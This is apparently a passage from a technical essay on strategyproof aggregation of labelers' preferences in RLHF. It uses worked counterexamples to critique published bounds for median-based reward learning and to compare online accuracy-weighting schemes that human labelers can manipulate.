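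Corollary 4.6 fails in the same population. Under the corollary, with enough data, the algorithm should achieve at least a $1-O(\sqrt{d\log(k/\delta)/k})$ share of the best possible welfare, as long as the best welfare is a positive constant. That would be far better than the 1/*k* that strategyproof rules can guarantee without the box condition, but here the share is −1. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, Kleine Buening and colleagues still claim convergence to the optimal policy as the numbers of labelers and samples increase, and the only condition they name there is policy coverage, which does not limit skew.

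More comparisons can widen the gap, although the proof of the corollary implies that they could close it (the proof has *n* where the corollary has *k*). Suppose that 61 of 101 labelers have a weight of 0.1 and the other 40 have a weight of −1. With 1,000 comparisons each, the confidence intervals are too wide to determine the sign of the median, so the cautious learner picks *z* = 0 and average welfare is 0. With 20,000 each, the intervals are narrow enough to show that the median is positive, so the learner picks *z* = 1 and average welfare falls to −0.34.

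Symmetry alone does not rescue the lemma. Enough labelers must also have weights near the middle.

| Weights in the population | Mean | Median of a large sample | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 1 | 0.3 | About 0.3 | 0 |
| 60% at 0.1, 40% at 1 | 0.46 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 60% at 0.1, 40% at −1 | −0.34 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Half at 1.5, half at −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 or −0.5, by chance | 0 or 1 |

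In the last row the population is symmetric, yet the sample majority falls on each side about half the time at any sample size. In the second row the population is skewed, but using the median loses no welfare because only its sign affects the policy. For the normal distribution, convergence is faster than the theorem requires. The median has the wrong sign about a fifth of the time with 11 labelers and less than 1 per cent of the time with 101.

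Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the true parameters come from a ball of radius *B*, but they don't name a distribution. If the distribution were uniform, the lemma would hold, because every weight would be symmetric around zero. But the labelers' preferences would nearly cancel out. With four features ranging from −1 to 1, *B* = 1 and 100 labelers, the best policy would be worth only about 0.13 on average. That value shrinks at the same $\sqrt{d/k}$ rate as the bound, so the bound would not guarantee that the algorithm achieves any particular share of it.

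A bound that holds for every population has to depend on how much labelers disagree. When the mean and median of the labelers' weights have opposite signs on a feature that ranges from −1 to 1, the welfare loss is twice the size of the mean. The mean and median of any set of numbers are at most one standard deviation apart, so the loss on that feature is at most two standard deviations of the weights. This bound does not shrink as the group grows, but it is small when labelers nearly agree.

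Symmetry is plausible when labelers differ from a common view by small amounts in both directions, as they might on how formal an answer should be, but not when a feature matters a lot to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. For example, most users might mildly prefer answers without a note on wheelchair access, while those who need the note lose a lot without it.

A developer can look for such features by comparing the signs of the mean and median of the labelers' estimated weights. This gives labelers no new reason to lie as long as the comparison doesn't affect the policy. But the comparison will be misleading if labelers have exaggerated, and the median gives them no reason to report a weight's size accurately once its sign is clear.

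### The factor k

The factor *k* in the second term comes from how Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the movement of the median. They replace the labelers' true parameters with other plausible ones, one labeler at a time, and add up how far the median could move at each of the *k* steps.

This bound is far too conservative for a single feature. If no labeler's weight changes by more than *r*, the median can't change by more than *r*, because raising every weight by *r* would raise the median by exactly *r*. With 100 labelers, the factor makes the bound 100 times too large, and a developer who relied on it would collect 10,000 times as many comparisons as needed. Using the worst coverage among all labelers is also conservative, because one labeler with a very wide interval in a large group moves the median of the interval ends by at most one place in the ranking.

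Corollary 4.5 also covers labelers who all have the same reward function. The first term disappears, but the factor *k* stays, so the bound grows with each additional labeler even though they all agree. With one feature, the actual loss is at most 2*r*, where *r* is the radius of the intervals. If the intervals contain the true weight, the learner never picks the wrong sign, and it picks *z* = 0 only when the weight is too close to zero for the intervals to exclude zero.

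Adding labelers who agree can still do some harm, because the radius grows slowly with *k*. With 1,000 comparisons each and 95 per cent confidence, the radius is 0.15 for three labelers and 0.22 for 101. If everyone has a weight of 0.2, a group of three usually gets *z* = 1, while a group of 101 almost always gets *z* = 0. Pooling the larger group's 101,000 comparisons would have left no doubt about the weight's sign.

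### Correlated features

The proof in the March 2025 version of the paper contains an invalid step when there are several features. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound each movement of the median by the change in one labeler's parameter, measured with that labeler's covariance matrix. This step is valid only if the median follows the labeler on every feature or on none.

Suppose a labeler's comparisons mostly trade one feature against the other, so that the feature differences each have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9. These comparisons give a good estimate of how much the labeler values the policy *z* = (1, −1). If the labeler's parameter changes by (1, 1), that value doesn't change. But if this labeler is the median only on the first feature, the median changes by (1, 0) and the policy's value under the median changes by 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.46 that the inequality in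 the proof would give.

This error affects the theorem itself. Suppose a third of a large group have weights (1, −0.1), a third (0.1, −0.1) and a third (−0.8, −0.1). The mean and the median are both (0.1, −0.1), so using the median loses no welfare, and the best policy is (1, −1), which gives an average welfare of 0.2. The learner can estimate the parameters of the first and last thirds almost exactly. For the middle third, it can determine only that the first weight exceeds the second by 0.2, so the first could be anything from −0.4 to 0.6.

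Everyone's comparisons cover the best policy well, but the median on the first feature could be anything from −0.4 to 0.6, because it comes from the middle third of the group. The median on the second feature is always −0.1. So the learner leaves the first feature at 0 and picks (0, −1), which is worth 0.1. Even if the group grows and its members answer many more questions that trade the features against each other, half the achievable welfare is still lost, although both terms of Theorem 4.2 fall towards zero.

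A valid bound treats each feature separately. Let $r_{i,j}$ be the half-width of the interval for labeler *i*'s weight on feature *j*. The second part of the loss is then at most

$$2\sum_{j}|z^*_j|\,\max_i r_{i,j}.$$

This bound has no factor *k*, and it holds whether the learner uses ellipsoids or the boxes around them. With 20 uncorrelated features of equal variance, each running from −1 to 1, it is tighter than the original when there are five or more labelers. However, it requires comparisons that accurately determine the weight on every feature the best policy sets to a nonzero value, while the original required only good coverage of the best policy as a whole.

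### Labelers who exaggerate

Theorem 4.2 assumes that labelers answer honestly, but the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, so some labelers gain by exaggerating. Proposition 4.3 extends the bound to labelers who use a weakly dominant strategy, which is a way of answering that is at least as good for them as any other, no matter how the other labelers answer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that a labeler who reversed the sign of a weight could only push the policy the wrong way, so a weakly dominant strategy keeps all the signs. Such a strategy may inflate the weights, which moves that labeler's confidence set away from zero. They conclude that this inflation can only protect the sign of the median from estimation error, so it can't increase the loss.

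The conclusion is false for average welfare. In the earlier example, labeler 2 has a weight of 0.1 and changes the policy from *z* = 0 to *z* = 1 by answering as if the weight were 0.5. If labeler 3's weight is −0.9 instead of −0.4, the possible medians and the learner's choices stay the same, but the lie now lowers average welfare.

| | True weight | All honest, *z* = 0 | Labeler 2 exaggerates, *z* = 1 | Best for the group, *z* = −1 |
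|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Labeler 3 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average welfare | | 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Value at the true median | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Exaggeration raises the value at the median from 0 to 0.1, as the argument implies, but it doubles the loss of average welfare from 0.17 to 0.33 because labeler 3 loses the protection that caution had provided.

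The bound can still hold despite this mistake. With one feature, a labeler does best to report the largest weight the learner allows, with the true sign. If everyone does so and that weight exceeds the radius, no interval includes zero and the algorithm becomes a majority vote. The loss is then at most twice the distance between the true mean and median, so exaggeration does not break the guarantee in populations where the mean and median nearly coincide. In skewed populations, the guarantee fails even without exaggeration.

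### Average welfare or the majority's choice

The gap of 0.68 is a defect only if a developer should maximise average welfare. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, treat learning a reward function as a social choice problem and judge aggregation methods by established axioms instead. A majority vote on each feature gives every labeler equal influence, favours neither end of the feature, and needs no common unit of utility.

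That last advantage matters because careful answers look like strong preferences, so the 40 per cent with a weight of −1 may simply be more careful than the majority. But average welfare favours the minority as long as their true weight is more negative than −0.15, so carefulness would have to exaggerate their preferences almost sevenfold before the majority's choice was also best on average.

Averaging might not achieve the higher average welfare in practice, either. Suppose the learner follows the mean and limits each reported weight to between −1 and 1. Every labeler then does best to report 1 or −1. In the population with the 60 to 40 split, the mean of those reports is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the learner picks *z* = 1, as it would under the median. The loss of 0.68 is measured against a policy that averaging would find only if labelers passed up the gain from exaggerating. The median gives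 the same result as averaging these exaggerated reports, but it doesn't require anyone to lie, and labelers who are honest by habit don't lose influence.

The majority can choose a policy that is worse for every labeler than some alternative, a flaw that doesn't depend on comparing one person's utility with another's. Suppose there are five labelers and five features, each ranging from −1 to 1. Each labeler has a weight of −1 on two features and 0.1 on the other three, arranged so that every feature has two opponents and three mild supporters. The majority sets every feature to 1, which gives each labeler 0.3 − 2 = −1.7. Setting every feature to −1 would give each of them 1.7. The majority's choice therefore violates the common requirement that a rule never pick an option when another is better for everyone.

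Majority voting also gives a full vote to people who barely have a view. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite sixty years of research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the context. They argue that developers should establish whether answers measure real preferences before asking how to combine them. If the wording of a question pushes 60 per cent of labelers slightly one way, the policy follows that push under majority voting, while an average gives it little weight.

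A developer with outside knowledge of the stakes can recover some of this lost welfare, without losing strategyproofness, by requiring more than a simple majority. If supporters of a feature typically gain 0.1 and opponents lose 1, raising the feature increases average welfare only when more than 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, of labelers support it. The developer could set that threshold before collecting answers, for instance from evidence about what happens to patients who miss advice. If the developer instead calculated it from the labelers' reported weights, opponents would again have an incentive to lie, because they could raise the threshold by exaggerating.

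## When feedback is collected over many rounds

The guarantees so far assume that every labeler answers a fixed list of questions before the learner computes a policy. Many developers instead collect answers, update the model and then collect more, sometimes every week. These rounds differ from the steps of an MDP, over which a finished policy acts. Because the learner changes between rounds, a labeler may care how an answer affects their later influence and the questions that come next.

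### Weights that follow accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study *N* labelers over *T* rounds. In each round, all labelers see the same prompts, each with two responses. For each pair, a labeler reports a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the first response is the better one. The system takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it. Customers then use the model, and their experience shows which response was better. The outcome is 1 if it was the first and 0 if it was the second. Each labeler starts with a weight of 1, and with one question per round the update is

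$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\,\big(1-\alpha\,(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. With several questions, the system averages the squared errors.

Labelers in this model want to maximize their total weight over all rounds. Suppose a labeler believes the outcome will be 1 with probability *q* and reports *r*. The expected squared error is $(r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at *r* = *q*. If *q* = 0.7, the honest report has an expected error of 0.21, while a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.30.

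The system aims to match the most accurate single labeler, whom it can identify only in hindsight. Its regret is its total squared error minus that labeler's. Hao and Duan prove that, with a suitable $\alpha$, regret is at most $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. For five labelers, this bound is about 60 after 500 rounds, or 0.12 per round, and about 600 after 50,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies the same update to questions of fact, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is busy. Road sensors or transmission records later reveal the answer. If these sources are wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, a worker's best report differs from their belief by at most $\epsilon$, and average regret rises by at most $2\epsilon$.

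They also show that an accurate newcomer eventually overtakes an established worker, but this can be slow. With 50 workers and 500 rounds, $\alpha$ is about 0.08. A newcomer who starts with a tenth of the established worker's weight and has an expected squared error 0.1 lower may need about 280 rounds to catch up.

In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate worker held more than 90 per cent of the weight after 500 rounds. In a second version, where the platform gets feedback from only one worker per round, the most accurate worker's chance of being selected was still close to 80 per cent after 2,500 rounds.

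Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, to judge whether WiFi channels were busy. Over 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples, their rule had the highest win rate of the methods they tried, including the median. The win rate is the share of test questions that the tuned model gets right and the original gets wrong. It doesn't subtract answers that tuning made wrong, so a model that corrected 30 per cent of the answers and made 40 per cent wrong would still score 30 per cent. The reports came from radio measurements with different levels of noise, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to the incentives.

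### Why Hedge rewards exaggeration

Hedge, a standard method for learning whom to trust, uses an exponential instead:

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\, e^{-\eta\,(\text{report}-\text{outcome})^2}.$$

Under this rule, each additional unit of error reduces a labeler's weight by less than the one before. A labeler who believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.7 can therefore gain by reporting a higher number. This reduces the error if the outcome is 1 and increases it if the outcome is 0, but the error in the second case is already larger, so each added unit removes less weight. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 1, the best report is about 0.81. The labeler's weight is then 0.965 if the outcome is 1 and 0.519 if it is 0, compared with 0.914 and 0.613 for an honest report. The expected weight rises from 0.824 to 0.831.

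The incentive nearly disappears at low learning rates, because the exponential is then almost a straight line. At $\eta$ = 0.1, the same labeler would report 0.709. In the simulations of Hao and Duan, Hedge's average regret did not fall as the number of rounds grew, even though they lowered the learning rate for longer runs. For 50 workers and 500 rounds, their formula gives a learning rate of 0.08, and at that rate a worker's best report is always within 0.01 of their belief. The simulated workers therefore probably exaggerated much more than was in their interest.

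### Total weight or share of the weight

The system divides each labeler's weight by the total, so a labeler's influence depends on their share of the total weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) shows that labelers who care about this share can gain by misreporting under the update Hao and Duan use.

Suppose nine labelers report 0 and the tenth believes that both outcomes are equally likely. If the outcome is 1, the other nine lose weight, so any weight that the tenth keeps is a larger share of the total. The tenth therefore cares more about being right in that case and reports more than 0.5. The best report is about 0.62 at a step size of 0.5 and about 0.53 at 0.14, the step size from Hao and Duan's formula for ten labelers and 100 rounds.

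Freeman and colleagues correct this by comparing each expert's error with the group's. If $\pi_i$ is an expert's share and $\ell_i$ their squared error, the new share is

$$\pi_i^{t+1} = \pi_i^t\Big(1-\eta\big(\ell_i^t-\textstyle\sum_j \pi_j^t\,\ell_j^t\big)\Big).$$

The shares always add up to 1, and an expert's next share falls linearly with their own error, so honesty is again optimal. Regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. The proof covers experts who care only about their share in the next round.

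*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) uses lotteries to handle experts who plan further ahead. Before each selection, the mechanism draws one expert at random for every past round and may give that expert a penalty point. The chance of a point ranges from 1/2 for a perfect forecast to 3/4 for the worst possible one. The expert with the fewest points then supplies the next forecast. An honest forecast minimises the expected chance of a point, whichever later round the expert hopes to be selected in.

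The drawback is that regret grows like $\sqrt{TN}$, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. With 100 experts, this makes regret roughly five times as large, ignoring constants. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no truthful mechanism can avoid this increase when experts plan ahead.

Their guarantee also requires each expert to regard the rounds as independent, and Hao and Duan's proof needs a similar assumption. Suppose a labeler thinks both outcomes are equally likely, but expects much easier questions later if the outcome is 1, which makes weight kept in that case worth twice as much. Under Hao and Duan's update, that labeler does best by reporting 2/3 instead of 1/2.

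### The median and the most accurate labeler

The system could instead take the median report in each round. If labelers want the result to be close to their own view, Moulin's theorem implies that honest reporting is optimal in each round. It is also optimal over all rounds, as long as answers don't affect later questions.

Hao and Duan nevertheless call the median untruthful, because in their model each labeler wants the system to select their own report. If the honest reports are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the labeler at 0.9 is never selected, but would have a chance if they also reported 0.5. In the resulting equilibrium everyone reports the same number, which need not match anyone's belief. Their 2026 paper drops this argument and proves only that the median has high regret, although its conclusion still lists the median among the untruthful methods.

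The regret is high because the median never gives more weight to workers who have been more accurate. In the five-worker simulation, the best worker's reports were within 0.1 of the right answer, while the others were off by about 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The median report is off by about 0.6, which adds roughly 0.36 to the regret per round. After 500 rounds the regret is about 180, three times the limit for Hao and Duan's rule, and it keeps growing at the same rate.

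This growth is a worst case, and the median can do better than following any one labeler. Suppose five labelers each have an independent 70 per cent chance of recognising the better response, and each reports a probability of 0.7 that the response they favour is better. Each labeler's expected squared error is 0.21, while the median's is about 0.155.

Neither result is an argument against using a median when labelers want different things. Regret measures the distance from a correct answer, and there is no correct answer when aggregating preferences offline. A labeler who dislikes being told to see a doctor is not making a mistake that more data would reveal. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure loss against the policy with the highest average utility, which may differ from what any individual labeler wants.

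Accuracy weights would leave such a labeler with almost no influence, because they reward labelers for predicting what customers prefer, regardless of what the labelers themselves prefer. Suppose 60 per cent of customers prefer answers with the advice. A labeler who predicts this and reports 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24. A labeler who reports their own dislike as 0 has an expected squared error of 0.6 and, after 500 rounds at the step size for five labelers, will typically have less than a ten-thousandth of the first labeler's weight.

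The model that Cai and Li use to filter inattentive users has a similar effect. Their ideal annotator prefers a response with a probability equal to the share of the population that prefers it. A user who consistently likes the weaker model's style would therefore get the lowest possible attentiveness score.

Without a verified outcome, a system may estimate labelers' accuracy from their agreement with one another, which gives them a reason to conform. Hao and Duan analyse a common method, expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating each labeler's reliability. Suppose five labelers each have an estimated reliability of 0.7, and four of them have picked the first response. With a uniform prior, the fifth labeler's new estimate is 0.66 after agreeing and 0.36 after disagreeing, whichever response is better.

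### When answers shape later questions

When the developer chooses later questions in response to earlier answers, labelers can affect coverage, which they can't do with a fixed list of questions. A vote that is strategyproof in each round may then be open to manipulation over several rounds.

Suppose three labelers vote in two rounds, and each vote should reflect only the immediate reward. In the first round, labeler 1 gets 0.1 from option X and 0 from option Y. The other two labelers are split, so labeler 1 decides. The state that follows Y is worth 1 to labeler 1, and the state that follows X is worth 0. Labeler 1 therefore gets a total of 1 by voting for Y, compared with 0.1 by voting honestly for X.

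If labelers voted on total reward instead, Y would be the honest choice here. But the value of the next state usually depends on how the others will vote in that state, so labelers would have to predict those votes. The earlier contest in which A faced B and the winner faced C had this problem, and a labeler gained by misreporting in the first vote.

A labeler can also gain by keeping the learner's estimates uncertain. Suppose labeler 1 has a weight of 1 on medical advice, and the other two labelers have weights of −0.1. The learner asks each labeler 400 questions about each feature, then 10,000 more about the feature on which the labelers disagree most. It uses the cautious median with a separate confidence interval for each feature, and can set advice to any value from −1 to 1.

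| | Labeler 1 answers honestly | Labeler 1 first poses as having a weight of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the extra questions go | Advice | Another feature |
| Intervals for labelers 2 and 3 on advice | About −0.15 to −0.05 | About −0.34 to 0.14 |
| Setting chosen for advice | −1 | 0 |
| Labeler 1's utility from advice | −1 | 0 |

If labeler 1 doesn't care about the other feature, they gain about 1 by lying. If the questions were fixed, separate intervals would limit the gain to twice the half-width of labeler 1's honest interval, or about 0.1. The limit doesn't hold here because labeler 1's answers have changed how much the learner knows about the other two labelers.

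The accuracy-based rules are open to a similar lie. In Hao and Duan's 2024 model, the latest version of the language model writes the responses for the next round, so reports can affect later questions. Their proof covers only a report's direct effect on the labeler's weight, not its effect on later questions. With one question per round, a report that is 0.3 away from the labeler's belief adds 0.09 to their expected squared error. If the report leads to a question on which they are 90 per cent sure instead of undecided, their next expected error falls from 0.25 to 0.09. This reduction of 0.16 is larger than the 0.09 added by the lie, so after that single question the labeler expects to have more weight than if they had been honest.

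Komiyama and colleagues rule out gains from planning ahead, but they assume that experts' beliefs about every round are fixed before the first round and that each outcome becomes public. The first assumption can fail when later questions depend on earlier answers, and the second fails for matters of taste, which have no outcome to make public.

### Fixing the questions or accepting a weaker guarantee

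A developer who wants the offline guarantee should choose every comparison before seeing any answers. But as the model changes, its new responses may combine features in ways that those comparisons hardly covered. The developer then has to accept poorer coverage or start again with a new set of comparisons, in which case labelers may answer the first set with the second in mind.

The learner can safely adapt each labeler's questions if they depend only on that labeler's own earlier answers, because nobody can then change the learner's information about anyone else. If each feature has its own interval and the achievable policies form a box, the earlier limit on the gain from lying still holds, based on the intervals that honest answers would produce. These intervals must remain valid when questions depend on earlier answers, which usually makes them wider. This option also rules out the usual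 training cycle, in which a model trained on everyone's answers generates the next responses.

A developer who keeps that cycle can still use a rule that is strategyproof within each round. Labelers who think only about the current round have no reason to lie. Those who plan ahead can gain at most the difference between their best and worst possible later rounds. In the two-round vote, that limit is 1, and labeler 1 gains 0.9. The developer can lower the limit by collecting most answers on a fixed list of questions and letting those answers affect only a few low-stakes later questions.
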